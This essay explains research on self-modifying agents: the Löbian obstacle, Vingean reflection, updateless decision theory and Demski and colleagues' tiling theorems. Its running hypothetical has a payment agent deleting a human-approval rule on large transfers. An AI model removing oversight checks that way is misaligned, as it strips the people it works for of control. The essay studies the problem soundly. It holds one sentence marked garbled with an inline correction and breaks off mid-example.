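# Trust and deference in place of proof in research on self-modifying agents

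## What tiling is and why proof ran into trouble

A self-modifying agent can change the rules by which it makes decisions. The usual example is a computer program with access to its own source code, but similar questions arise when a program writes another program to take over its work, or when a person hands a job to a machine. Ordinary decision theory offers little help here. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the traditional models place the agent outside its environment, so it never has to reason about its own parts as things in the world it might alter.

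Much of the work on such agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the subject and gave its first formal model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The agent that may rewrite itself or build a replacement is called the predecessor, and the agent that makes decisions afterwards is called the successor. The two are often the same machine at different times.

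A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in itself or in its successors. The word comes from floor tiles, though here the pattern repeats over time instead of space. Suppose a company runs its payments through an AI agent whose goal is to settle invoices quickly, and whose code makes any transfer above $10,000 wait an hour for a human's approval. Once the agent can edit its own code, it has a reason to delete the approval rule and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, so the rule does not tile. If the agent also cared about avoiding mistaken payments, and expected the human reviewers to catch enough of them to make up for the delay, it would keep the rule and write it into any replacement. But then that concern and that expectation have to last as well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) argue more generally that a desirable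 property will seldom tile in isolation, because whatever the argument for its survival rests on must survive too. Researchers therefore end up studying a whole design for an agent.

An agent's makers could deny it access to its code, but Demski (2024) argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that if an AI system would drop its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and must take care never to give it that chance. A reader of that essay suggested setting full self-improvement aside and working on systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski replied that when nobody knows what algorithm a trained system has ended up running, nobody can rule out inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that such inner agents will arise.

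Demski and colleagues see four uses for tiling theorems, depending on who has to trust whom. The payment agent is a case of AI trusting AI, where the aim is to preserve a safety property through successive modifications. When the predecessor is a human and the successor is an AI, tiling becomes one form of the alignment problem, which is whether people who built AI systems to a given proposal would have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and colleagues think this may matter more than the AI-to-AI case, since it bears on which properties are worth preserving. When the predecessor is an AI and the successor is a human, tiling becomes a model of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI that trusts the human's decision in the relevant sense doesn't want to prevent it, encourage it or otherwise manipulate the person making it.

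The remaining use of agent-to-agent tiling is as a test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends its own replacement is in some sense inconsistent, and this test is hard to pass. Causal decision theory, under which an agent weighs only what its act will cause, fails it in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. If it could have rewritten itself before the prediction, however, it would have become an agent that takes only the closed box.

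Demski and colleagues acknowledge that none of this yields much practical advice so far. *Seeking Collaborators* also raises the concern that researchers might solve the AI-to-AI problem completely and still learn little about when humans can trust AI, because the AI-to-AI theorems tend to treat the agent's values as fully specified.

### The proof-based rule and the Löbian obstacle

The agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied takes an action only after proving, in a fixed formal system T, that the action meets the agent's goal. Suppose that T contains ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to express statements about T's own proofs. In simplified notation, G(b) means "action b meets the goal" and Prov(A) means "T proves A".

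Now suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same goal, the same system T and the same rule. One would expect an identical successor to be the easiest case.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the predecessor must prove that it meets the goal. That means proving that G(b) holds for whatever action b the successor takes.
2. The predecessor knows the successor's rule. It can therefore prove that if the successor takes b, then Prov(G(b)).
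3. To get from there to G(b), it needs the statement Prov(G(b)) → G(b): if it is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system of this kind proves Prov(A) → A only for those sentences A that it proves anyway. So the predecessor has the missing statement only for actions that it has already proved good one by one.

This is the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A, and we add the negation of A to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove A. This is equivalent to saying that T together with not-A is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T contradicts not-A and thus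 proves A.

Harmful actions cause a problem even though the successor will never take them. Let b be such an action. Going by the successor's rule alone, the predecessor can exclude b only by proving that T does not prove G(b). But an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that T fails to prove some sentence would also prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the predecessor cannot prove that. The predecessor therefore cannot exclude b this way, even if T is sound and the successor would in fact behave well.

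Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler version. A machine may perform some action only once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same formal system it uses, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine still cannot act, because it has learned only that A is provable. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long for it ever to write out.

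The obvious fix is to let Prov(A) license whatever A licenses, but Weaver shows that this solves the assistant's case and few others. The machine might prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, yet be unable to prove "for all n, A(n)", which is the sentence it needs. Or it might prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either half. Deleting the word "provable" from sentences before deciding what they license is a cruder fix, and it can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. With the provability claims deleted, that theorem becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

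Weaver's own remedy replaces provability with a looser notion, assertibility, and drops the law of excluded middle for statements about it. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible. But it has no general principle for inferring A from "A is assertible", so the machine can act only if its designers accept assertibility as good enough. Another approach is to have the successor use a system T and the predecessor use T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. The predecessor can then approve the successor, but the successor can approve only something weaker than T, and so on. Each generation can trust the next, but the systems keep getting weaker, whereas tiling requires the same pattern to repeat.

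The difficulty extends well beyond arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. These logics assume that an agent believes whatever the logic proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. Once self-referring sentences are allowed, these assumptions are enough to prove Löb's theorem. A logic of knowledge also assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. A logic of belief has only the weaker principle that the agent never believes a contradiction. But "I do not believe a contradiction" is equivalent to "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", which has the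 form Löb's theorem requires, so the contradiction becomes provable. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this problem.

### Successors that nobody can foresee

A predecessor that could work out in advance every action its successor will take could avoid the obstacle without any new logic. It could prove each action good separately, so it would never have to appeal to the soundness of T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not accept this as a solution, because their Vingean principle requires a tiling result to allow for a predecessor that cannot predict its successor's particular actions. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who found that an author cannot write a character much cleverer than the author is.

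The principle seems right because, as MIRI's *Robust Delegation* notes, the point of delegating is to avoid having to do all the work oneself. One wants a successor that learns things its maker does not know and has skills its maker lacks. A predecessor that can compute everything the successor will do already has the successor's abilities, and gains at most some convenience by building it. Likewise, an agent that can settle today what it will decide tomorrow in every situation that might arise has already done tomorrow's thinking. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, connect this with the prospect of systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence, where such foresight would be least available.

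People can trust things they cannot predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its move in a given position; if they could, they would have been able to play chess at its level themselves. But they had a more abstract, well-founded belief that it was searching the tree of possible moves effectively and in order to win. In the formal theory, the predecessor may likewise refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "whatever action b the successor takes". The four-step argument above follows this rule, which is why it needed a general link between proof and truth.

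### From proof to expectation

An agent that maximises expected utility can act without proof. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, and estimates how probable each outcome is under each action. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities, E(u | a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o. Suppose the payment agent thinks a new version of itself has a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth 0, while staying as it is will bring 90 for certain. The new version has an expected utility of 99, so the agent builds it. Under the proof-based rule, the 1 per cent chance of the worse outcome would have stopped it.

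An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Normally, an agent revises its prior based on what it observes, then uses the revised probabilities to make decisions. In some decision theories, the agent instead keeps using its prior, and chooses the response to each observation that is best according to that prior. Updateless decision theory is one of these, and Demski and colleagues prove their tiling theorems for it.

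As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, does not carry over when probabilities replace proofs. In the probabilistic version, "T proves A" becomes "A has probability at least 1 − a", where a is small. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if T proves A, then T also proves that it proves A. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities has only an approximate version of this. If A has probability at least 1 − a, the reasoner can be practically certain that A has probability at least 1 − a − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The usual proof fails here because it needs b to be zero.

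A counterexample also rules out any other proof of Löb's theorem for this reasoner. Let F be any contradiction. The reasoner can refute F, so it knows that not-F has a probability close to 1. If it also knows that the probabilities of F and not-F add up to 1, it knows that F has a probability below one half. It can therefore prove the sentence "if F has probability at least one half, then F", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for this reasoner, it could also prove F, which is a contradiction. A purely logical system cannot make the same argument about itself. It can refute F, but to conclude that it will never also prove F, it would have to know that it is consistent.

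Armstrong's observation removes a logical barrier to an agent trusting its successor, but the agent still needs some reason to expect the successor to choose well, and Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. It was also unclear what sort of machine could have the self-knowledge that the argument assumes. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) introduced a theory by Christiano and others of probabilities that describe themselves, but warned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. The theory still needed a version that a computer could run, and someone had to work through the case of a self-modifying agent that used it.

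MIRI researchers later devised the reflective oracle, which lets agents with probabilistic beliefs hold hypotheses about themselves and about others like them. The oracle lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* acknowledges that this solves the problem of self-representation but objects that nothing in our universe appears able to compute this way. An agent with the oracle can also foresee what its successor will do, so a tiling theorem for such agents would not address the Vingean problem.

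Demski nevertheless gave up on proof. In 2024 a reader asked how much the Löbian obstacle still mattered. Demski replied that probabilistic tiling results seem capable of being strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that maximising expected value is a better picture of how agents behave anyway. Demski also criticised the proof-based rule as an approach to safety, because it has the agent prove some safety condition for every action it takes. Demski would rather researchers proved properties of the system as a whole, including that those properties tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and then checked what happens when the assumptions are slightly false.

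This last reason seems the strongest, since a rule that requires certainty about every action would leave most agents unable to do anything outside a toy problem.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The complaint about safety is the weightiest of these, since a rule that demands certainty of every action would leave most agents unable to do anything outside a toy problem."]

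The rest of the case is a prediction about how the research will go. When Demski wrote, the probabilistic approach had produced only a limited tiling result. Demski still expects Löb-style reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, and hopes to rebuild it on a lemma by James Payor. In 2025, Payor published a tiling result that still uses proof.

Moving to probabilities is also difficult, because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and no real reasoner does. For example, the definition of π determines the digit in its 10^100th decimal place, but nobody has the computing power to calculate it, so it is sensible to give each of the ten digits a probability of about one tenth. A predecessor may be uncertain about its successor in the same way if it has the complete source code but no time to run it. This kind of uncertainty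 is called logical uncertainty or, as Demski and colleagues prefer, computational uncertainty.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner designed to handle computational uncertainty. The classic defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept some set of bets that is sure to lose money, called a Dutch book. Requiring a reasoner to avoid every such set of bets is too strict under computational uncertainty, because a bookmaker with unlimited computing power could always win by working out the digits of π. Garrabrant and several co-authors therefore relaxed the requirement in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences and keeps revising them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited sum. If a fast program could spot a pattern in the sentences that turn out true and keep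 making money from it, the inductor's probabilities must eventually reflect the pattern. This guarantee applies only in the long run, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything.

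## Trust as not wanting to change the successor

An agent that gives up on proof needs another test for whether to leave its successor alone. Demski and colleagues say that a predecessor trusts a successor if it does not prefer to modify the successor when given the opportunity. The predecessor and successor are each an agent at the moment of a single decision, so the payment agent on Monday can trust or distrust the payment agent on Tuesday. Tiling then requires the agent at each earlier moment to trust the agent at later ones.

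Trust in this sense is relative to a particular set of modifications. Suppose the payment agent can edit only the wording of its emails to suppliers. It may see no reason to change the wording, and so trust its later self with emails, but it would still delete the approval rule as soon as it could edit that part of its code. A tiling result bears on safety only if the set includes modifications that would destroy the property one wants to keep. An agent that expects neither gain nor loss from deleting the rule also meets the definition of trust, although it has no reason to keep the rule.

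### Policies and self-modifying actions

In the formal model, an agent receives an observation and responds with an action. Each observation o has its own set of available actions, and anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation. A policy π is a table that gives an available action for every observation. Each line of the table, an observation paired with an action, is a policy-point.

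Each self-modifying action a has a list, mod(a), of the policy-points that it forces into the agent's policy. It also has a counterpart, â, which looks the same to an onlooker but modifies nothing. In the paper's example, a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, and the counterpart is to pretend to solder them.

With these pieces one can strip the self-modifications out of a policy and keep the behaviour they would have produced. If the policy π responds to observation o with a self-modifying action a, then eliminating a takes three changes to the table:

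1. At o, replace a with its harmless counterpart â.
2. At every other observation listed in mod(a), enter the action that a would have forced.
3. Leave every other line as it was.

Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the *effective policy*, eff(π). Suppose the payment agent's policy is to delete the approval rule during Monday's maintenance and hold a $20,000 invoice for approval on Tuesday. Deleting the rule forces the agent to pay Tuesday's invoice at once, whatever its table contained before. The effective policy is therefore to pretend to delete the rule on Monday and pay at once on Tuesday. An outsider would see the same events under either policy.

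The procedure has to end and give the same result whichever modification one eliminates first. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude decision problems in which two modifications force different responses to the same observation, or in which modifications trigger one another in an endless loop. They avoid explicitly mentioning time or causes, in keeping with the spirit of updateless decision theory. But these restrictions bring back a notion of time, since an action cannot usefully modify a choice the agent has already made.

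The model simplifies self-modification in other ways. A real agent would edit its source code, which would change its policy, but the model takes the list of changed policy-points as given. These changes cannot depend on the current policy, and a modification always succeeds. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reports that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

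### Counterfactual mugging

The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai considered the problem from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, which must choose an output using its own source code and a string containing all its memories and sensory data. Roughly, a UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to if it had considered beforehand that it might end up in this situation.

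Counterfactual mugging shows how much this can differ from ordinary advice. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. The problem is whether you should pay when you know these rules and the coin has landed heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on the result of the toss refuses, whether it follows causal decision theory or evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own act as evidence about the world. A UDT agent keeps using the probabilities from before the toss, so it pays. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across one's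 possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100.

The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with stakes of $100 and $10,000. Nesov pointed out that someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay, but that the person Omega approaches learns of the game only after the toss. In the discussion, a reader proposed a rival being, No-mega, that rewards people who would have refused Omega. If the two beings are equally likely, it is unclear why an agent should prepare for Omega and not for No-mega. Another reader calculated that, when the prizes are ten times the payment, paying is the better policy as long as the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. UDT therefore recommends whichever policy does best on the agent's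 prior, which is not always paying.

The case matters for tiling whether or not paying is rational. Suppose an agent would refuse to pay after seeing heads. If it hears about the game before the toss, it expects to gain $45 by rewriting itself into an agent that pays, so by the definition above it does not trust its successor. A UDT agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, because its successor will pay anyway.

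Evidential decision theory has the same trouble in a case called XOR blackmail. *UDT1.01*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, gives a numerical example. Your house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends you a letter if either you have termites or you will respond to the letter by sending Omega $100, but not both. An evidential agent that receives the letter reasons that paying means it has no termites and refusing means it has them, so it pays. But people who would pay get the letter 99 per cent of the time and lose $199 on average, including the cost of termites, while people who would refuse lose $100 on average. An evidential agent would therefore want to become a refuser before any letter came. UDT refuses without needing to change.

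Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a causal agent allowed to repair itself would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure. In one of their cases, a rogue researcher has stolen a copy of an agent's original source code and uses it to predict whether the agent would give in to blackmail. Before the researcher decides whether to go ahead, the agent has a chance to modify itself. The researcher takes this chance into account, so the agent would do better to become one that never gives in. But a causal agent believes it cannot influence the stolen copy, so it sees nothing to gain from the change. Such an agent may have no wish to change itself and still be easy to exploit, which is why tiling alone does not make a decision theory good.

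### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. Let E be the expectation under the agent's prior and u its utility. At observation o, UDT 1.0 takes the available action a that maximises

E(u | at o, I do a).

Its successor, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies and adopts the policy π that maximises

E(u | my policy is π).

It then looks up what π prescribes for the observation it received. The conditions after the bar are sentences in the agent's own language. The agent has not yet worked out what it will do, so it can consider each condition in turn without contradicting itself.

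Dai originally expected the two rules to agree. As Dai explained in a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes, UDT 1.0 accounts for logical correlations between instances of the same agent, and Dai had assumed that finding the best overall strategy would "fall out of" finding the best action each time. An apparent counterexample in 2010 led to UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues give a simple case where the rules can lead to different choices. Someone offers an agent a choice between a red button and a green one, then erases its memory of choosing, tells it that this is the second time, and offers the choice again. The agent knows throughout that it will receive $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice because that policy pays the most.

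UDT 1.0 has to guess what it does on the other occasion. Suppose it gives probability p to its other choice being green, whatever it does now. Pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so green is better only if p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. An agent with this prior presses red both times and collects $5. Its prediction that its other choice would probably be red turns out to be correct, so better information about what it actually does would not lead it to press green.

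Without the reminder that this is the second time, the two occasions would present the same observation, a single line of the policy would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green. The agent would also press green if it believed strongly enough that its two choices were correlated. If it were sure they would match, green would be worth $10 and red $5. But nothing in UDT 1.0 guarantees that belief. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory with a "mathematical intuition", a function that assigns a probability to each way the world might go if the algorithm gave a certain output. The theory's inventor left open how this function reaches its probabilities, so the theory does not settle whether the agent sees its choices as linked.

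Diffractor's essay describes the situation as a game in which the players are the same agent in different circumstances. Updating would give the players different goals, since each would care only about its own branch of events. Without updating, they share a utility function, but they can still settle on a set of choices, such as red twice, that is worse than another available set but that no player can improve by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium).

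So agents with the same values can fail to trust each other. Both button-pressers want the same money for the same agent, but each would like to control the other's hand. Differences in belief have a similar effect. Two payment agents may both want to settle only genuine invoices, but if one thinks a certain supplier is a fraud, it will want to stop the other from paying that supplier. An agent may also wrongly doubt that another agent shares its values, and so prefer to keep the money under its own control.

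### A tiling theorem for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT before theirs, though part of the theory's appeal had always been that agents using it seemed to have no need to bind themselves. Any such theorem needs some assumption about the environment, because the environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. The usual assumption is that the decision problem is fair, meaning that the outcome may depend on what an agent does but not on how it thinks or what it runs on. For example, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

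*Policy Fairness* makes this precise. If two policies π₁ and π₂ have the same effective policy, the agent must expect the same utility from both:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | my policy is π₁) = E(u | my policy is π₂).

Omega satisfies Policy Fairness in counterfactual mugging because it responds only to whether the agent would pay, not to its reasoning. A bank that audited the payment agent's code and closed its account on finding an edit would violate Policy Fairness, provided the agent knew about the audits. An agent that only pretended to edit its code would keep the account. Policy Fairness also rules out a common motive for rewriting software, making it run faster, if the speed itself affects the outcome.

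An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016), made a similar assumption called "modification independence". This means that neither an agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues called the condition on beliefs mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. They also saw an advantage in not making the utility function punish self-modification, since some changes are beneficial and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

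Theorem 1: under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

To prove this, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modifications, so applying eff again changes nothing, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness the agent expects the same utility from both. Every self-modifying policy thus has an equally good counterpart without self-modification, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others.

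For the payment agent, this means that deleting the approval rule on Monday gains nothing over pretending to delete it and then paying at once on Tuesday. If paying at once is an available action and the agent expects more utility from it, UDT 1.1 will pay at once and has no need to modify itself first. The theorem protects the agent's way of making decisions, but it protects the approval rule only if the agent's utility and beliefs already favour waiting for approval. The theorem also does not cover a rule that makes paying at once unavailable, because no modification in this model can give the agent an option it lacked.

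Demski and colleagues find the result "not very satisfying" for another reason. The agent chooses all its responses in advance with a single maximisation, so there are not really two decision points, with the agent at one having to trust the agent at the other. Repeating the calculation at each decision makes no difference, because the agent still does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself. This conflicts with the Vingean principle, because the predecessor already knows everything its successor will do.

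It also requires more computation than any real agent could perform. Diffractor's essay estimates how much computation UDT 1.1 needs for an agent that acts repeatedly and remembers everything it has observed. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which the agent may have to act, and so 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. Clever searching cannot avoid this in general, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards that policy and punishes every deviation from it. Progress would require restricting the environments that the agent considers.

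### A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 will not always trust itself, though it looks more promising because it chooses each response while uncertain about the rest. Suppose that in the button example the agent can also press green on the first occasion in a way that forces green on the second. This guarantees $10. At p = 0.2 the agent's best alternative is red, worth $4, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

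Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with a further assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Let σ be the policy that the agent actually ends up with. For any policy π, if

E(u | my policy is π) ≥ E(u | my policy is σ),

then for every observation o,

E(u | at o, I do π(o)) ≥ E(u | at o, I do σ(o)).

In words, if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, then each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good individually. The agent that presses red twice violates this condition even when it cannot modify itself. Pressing green twice is the better policy, worth $10 rather than $5, but at p = 0.2 pressing green looks worse than pressing red.

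If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never ranks a self-modifying action above every action that leaves the agent unmodified (Theorem 2).

Suppose that it did so at some observation o.

1. UDT 1.0 takes the best action available, so σ(o) must be self-modifying, and it must be strictly better than every available action that is not.
2. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy eff(σ) is exactly as good as σ when judged as a whole.
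3. By Policy Coordination, the action that eff(σ) prescribes at o must then look at least as good as σ(o).
4. But eff(σ) contains no self-modifying actions, so by step 1 its action at o must look strictly worse than σ(o). This is a contradiction.

The proof applies Policy Coordination to only one alternative, the effective policy. In that case, the assumption is that if the agent would modify itself, behaving the same way without the modification must look at least as good. This is very close to the theorem's conclusion.

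The assumption is also stronger than the escape from the red trap suggests. Suppose that p = 0.9. The agent now presses green on both occasions without help, and Policy Coordination holds if the agent has no way to bind itself. But if it can force its second choice, it values doing so at $10 and pressing green while leaving the second choice free at only $9, so it strictly prefers to force the choice. Policy Coordination then fails, although the agent would have chosen correctly anyway. The same happens at any p below 1. In this example, the theorem therefore applies only to an agent that is certain its other choice will be green, and the Vingean principle was meant to avoid requiring that kind of foresight.

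Demski and colleagues consider Theorem 2 better than Theorem 1 but still unsatisfying. They say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of anything it knows about how it makes them. Their third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about its own decision rule.

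## Trusting a choice one cannot predict

In the third theorem of *Understanding Trust*, the agent knows how it will make its other decision but not what it will decide. It follows UDT 1.0, so it picks one response at a time. On Monday the payment agent may know that on Tuesday it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, without having worked out whether that is to pay the $20,000 invoice at once or hold it for approval. Demski and colleagues give conditions under which knowing this is enough for the agent to leave Tuesday's choice alone. Their approach grew out of work by Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen during an internship at MIRI.

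The argument depends on the difference between naming an action and describing it. "On Tuesday I hold the invoice" names an action, while "on Tuesday I do whatever my calculation returns" only describes one. An agent that has not done the calculation may expect different utility from the two, even if the calculation would return "hold".

Let o be the present observation and o′ a different one, and write

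V(a) = E(u | at o, I do a),

V′(b) = E(u | at o′, I do b),

V(a, b) = E(u | at o, I do a, and at o′, I do b).

We can also replace b with a description of an action. Let K stand for "whichever action b has the highest V′(b)", which is the UDT 1.0 rule applied at o′. Let J stand for "whichever action b belongs to the best pair", meaning the b with the highest maximum of V(a, b) over a. Here a ranges over the harmless actions at o, which are those that modify nothing. V(a, K) is then what the agent expects from doing a now and the action K describes at o′.

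### The five assumptions

In *Limited Self-Modification*, each self-modifying action m changes the agent's response to exactly one observation o′, which must differ from the one at which the agent takes m. Action m forces the agent to respond to o′ with an action c, which must not be self-modifying, so one modification cannot set off another.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* applies the idea of fairness to a single action. If m̂ is the harmless counterpart of m, then

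V(m) = V(m̂, c).

Editing the code on Monday to force the payment on Tuesday must be worth exactly as much as pretending to edit the code and then paying on Tuesday anyway.

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* means that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0 at every observation. At o′ this gives

P(at o′, I do what K returns) = 1.

The agent need not know what K returns.

*Action Coordination* means that the agent is certain the two descriptions pick out the same action:

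P(K = J) = 1.

The action that looks best at o′ on its own must also belong to the best pair. The agent with the red and green buttons can violate this condition. When it assigns a probability of only 0.2 to its other choice being green, K returns red, but J returns green because the best pair is green twice.

*Faith in Joint Argmax* takes its name from argmax, the operation that returns the option with the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. With both maxima over a taken across the harmless actions, it requires that

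max over a of V(a, J) ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b).

The right-hand side is the value of the best pair of actions the agent could name. On the left-hand side, the agent names only its present action and leaves the other to the description J. The assumption requires the agent to expect no loss from doing this. Demski and colleagues state the assumption for any set of present actions, but the proof uses only the harmless ones.

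### The chain of inequalities

These assumptions imply that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Any self-modifying action m at o forces some c at o′.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, c), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification guarantees that there is a single forced action to write here.
2. V(m̂, c) ≤ max over a of V(a, c), because m̂ is itself one of the harmless actions.
3. This is at most the maximum of V(a, b) over both a and b, because c is one of the options for b.
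4. That is at most the maximum over a of V(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. V(a, J) = V(a, K), by Action Coordination.
6. V(a, K) = V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do what K returns, so supposing it adds nothing.

So V(m) is no greater than the value of the best harmless action. (In the paper's own proof, steps 4 and 5 cite "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination", which are other names for the same two assumptions.)

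The proof of Theorem 2 assumed that the agent's individual choices would look good whenever its policy did. Here the agent decides to leave the other choice free by reasoning from what it knows about its own decision rule, which is why Demski and colleagues regard the result as Vingean.

### The version in the appendix

An earlier variant, Theorem 4, replaces both of the assumptions that mention J. For each present action a, let J(a) be "whichever action b has the highest V(a, b)", the best reply to a. *Faith in Argmax* then requires that

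V(a, J(a)) ≥ max over b of V(a, b),

so the agent must expect its calculation of the best reply to do at least as well as any reply it could name. *Naive Action Coordination* requires the agent to be certain, for every harmless a, that J(a) = K. In other words, nothing harmless that it does now can change which action is best at o′.

The proof is shorter, because the present action stays fixed at m̂ throughout:

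V(m) = V(m̂, c) ≤ max over b of V(m̂, b) ≤ V(m̂, J(m̂)) = V(m̂, K) = V(m̂).

Theorem 4 also establishes more than Theorem 3, which shows only that some harmless action is at least as good as the modification. Theorem 4 shows that the modification's own harmless counterpart is at least as good. For example, if the payment agent considers editing its code on Monday, pretending to edit it would do at least as well.

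But Naive Action Coordination is hard to satisfy. In the button problem, the best reply to green is green and the best reply to red is red, so K cannot match both, whatever the agent's prior. Routine tasks also violate the assumption. If the payment agent pays an invoice on Monday, the best action on Tuesday is not to pay it again, but if the invoice is still unpaid, the best action may be to pay it. Action Coordination can hold in both cases because it concerns only the best pair of actions. Demski and colleagues judged Theorem 3 the better version and moved the other to an appendix.

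### Faith in a calculation not yet done

Suppose that on Tuesday the payment agent will pay a supplier either by bank transfer, which is worth 10, or by cheque, which is worth 6. Nothing it does on Monday affects these values. The agent will choose by calculating which is better, but on Monday it has not run the calculation and gives even odds to its returning either answer. If it thinks the answer tells it nothing about the payments themselves, it expects

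½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8

from its later choice. Faith in Argmax requires at least 10, so it fails. Binding Tuesday's choice to a transfer is worth 10 by Fine-Grained Fairness, so the agent edits its code.

Anyone who knows the two values can see that the calculation will return "transfer". The agent would have chosen correctly without the edit, and it makes the edit only because it doubts its own arithmetic.

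Suppose the odds are still even and the average values are still 10 and 6, but the agent now believes that the calculation's answer depends on something relevant, such as how reliable the bank's new system is.

| Tuesday's calculation returns | Probability | Value of transfer | Value of cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer | ½ | 14 | 2 |
| cheque | ½ | 6 | 10 |

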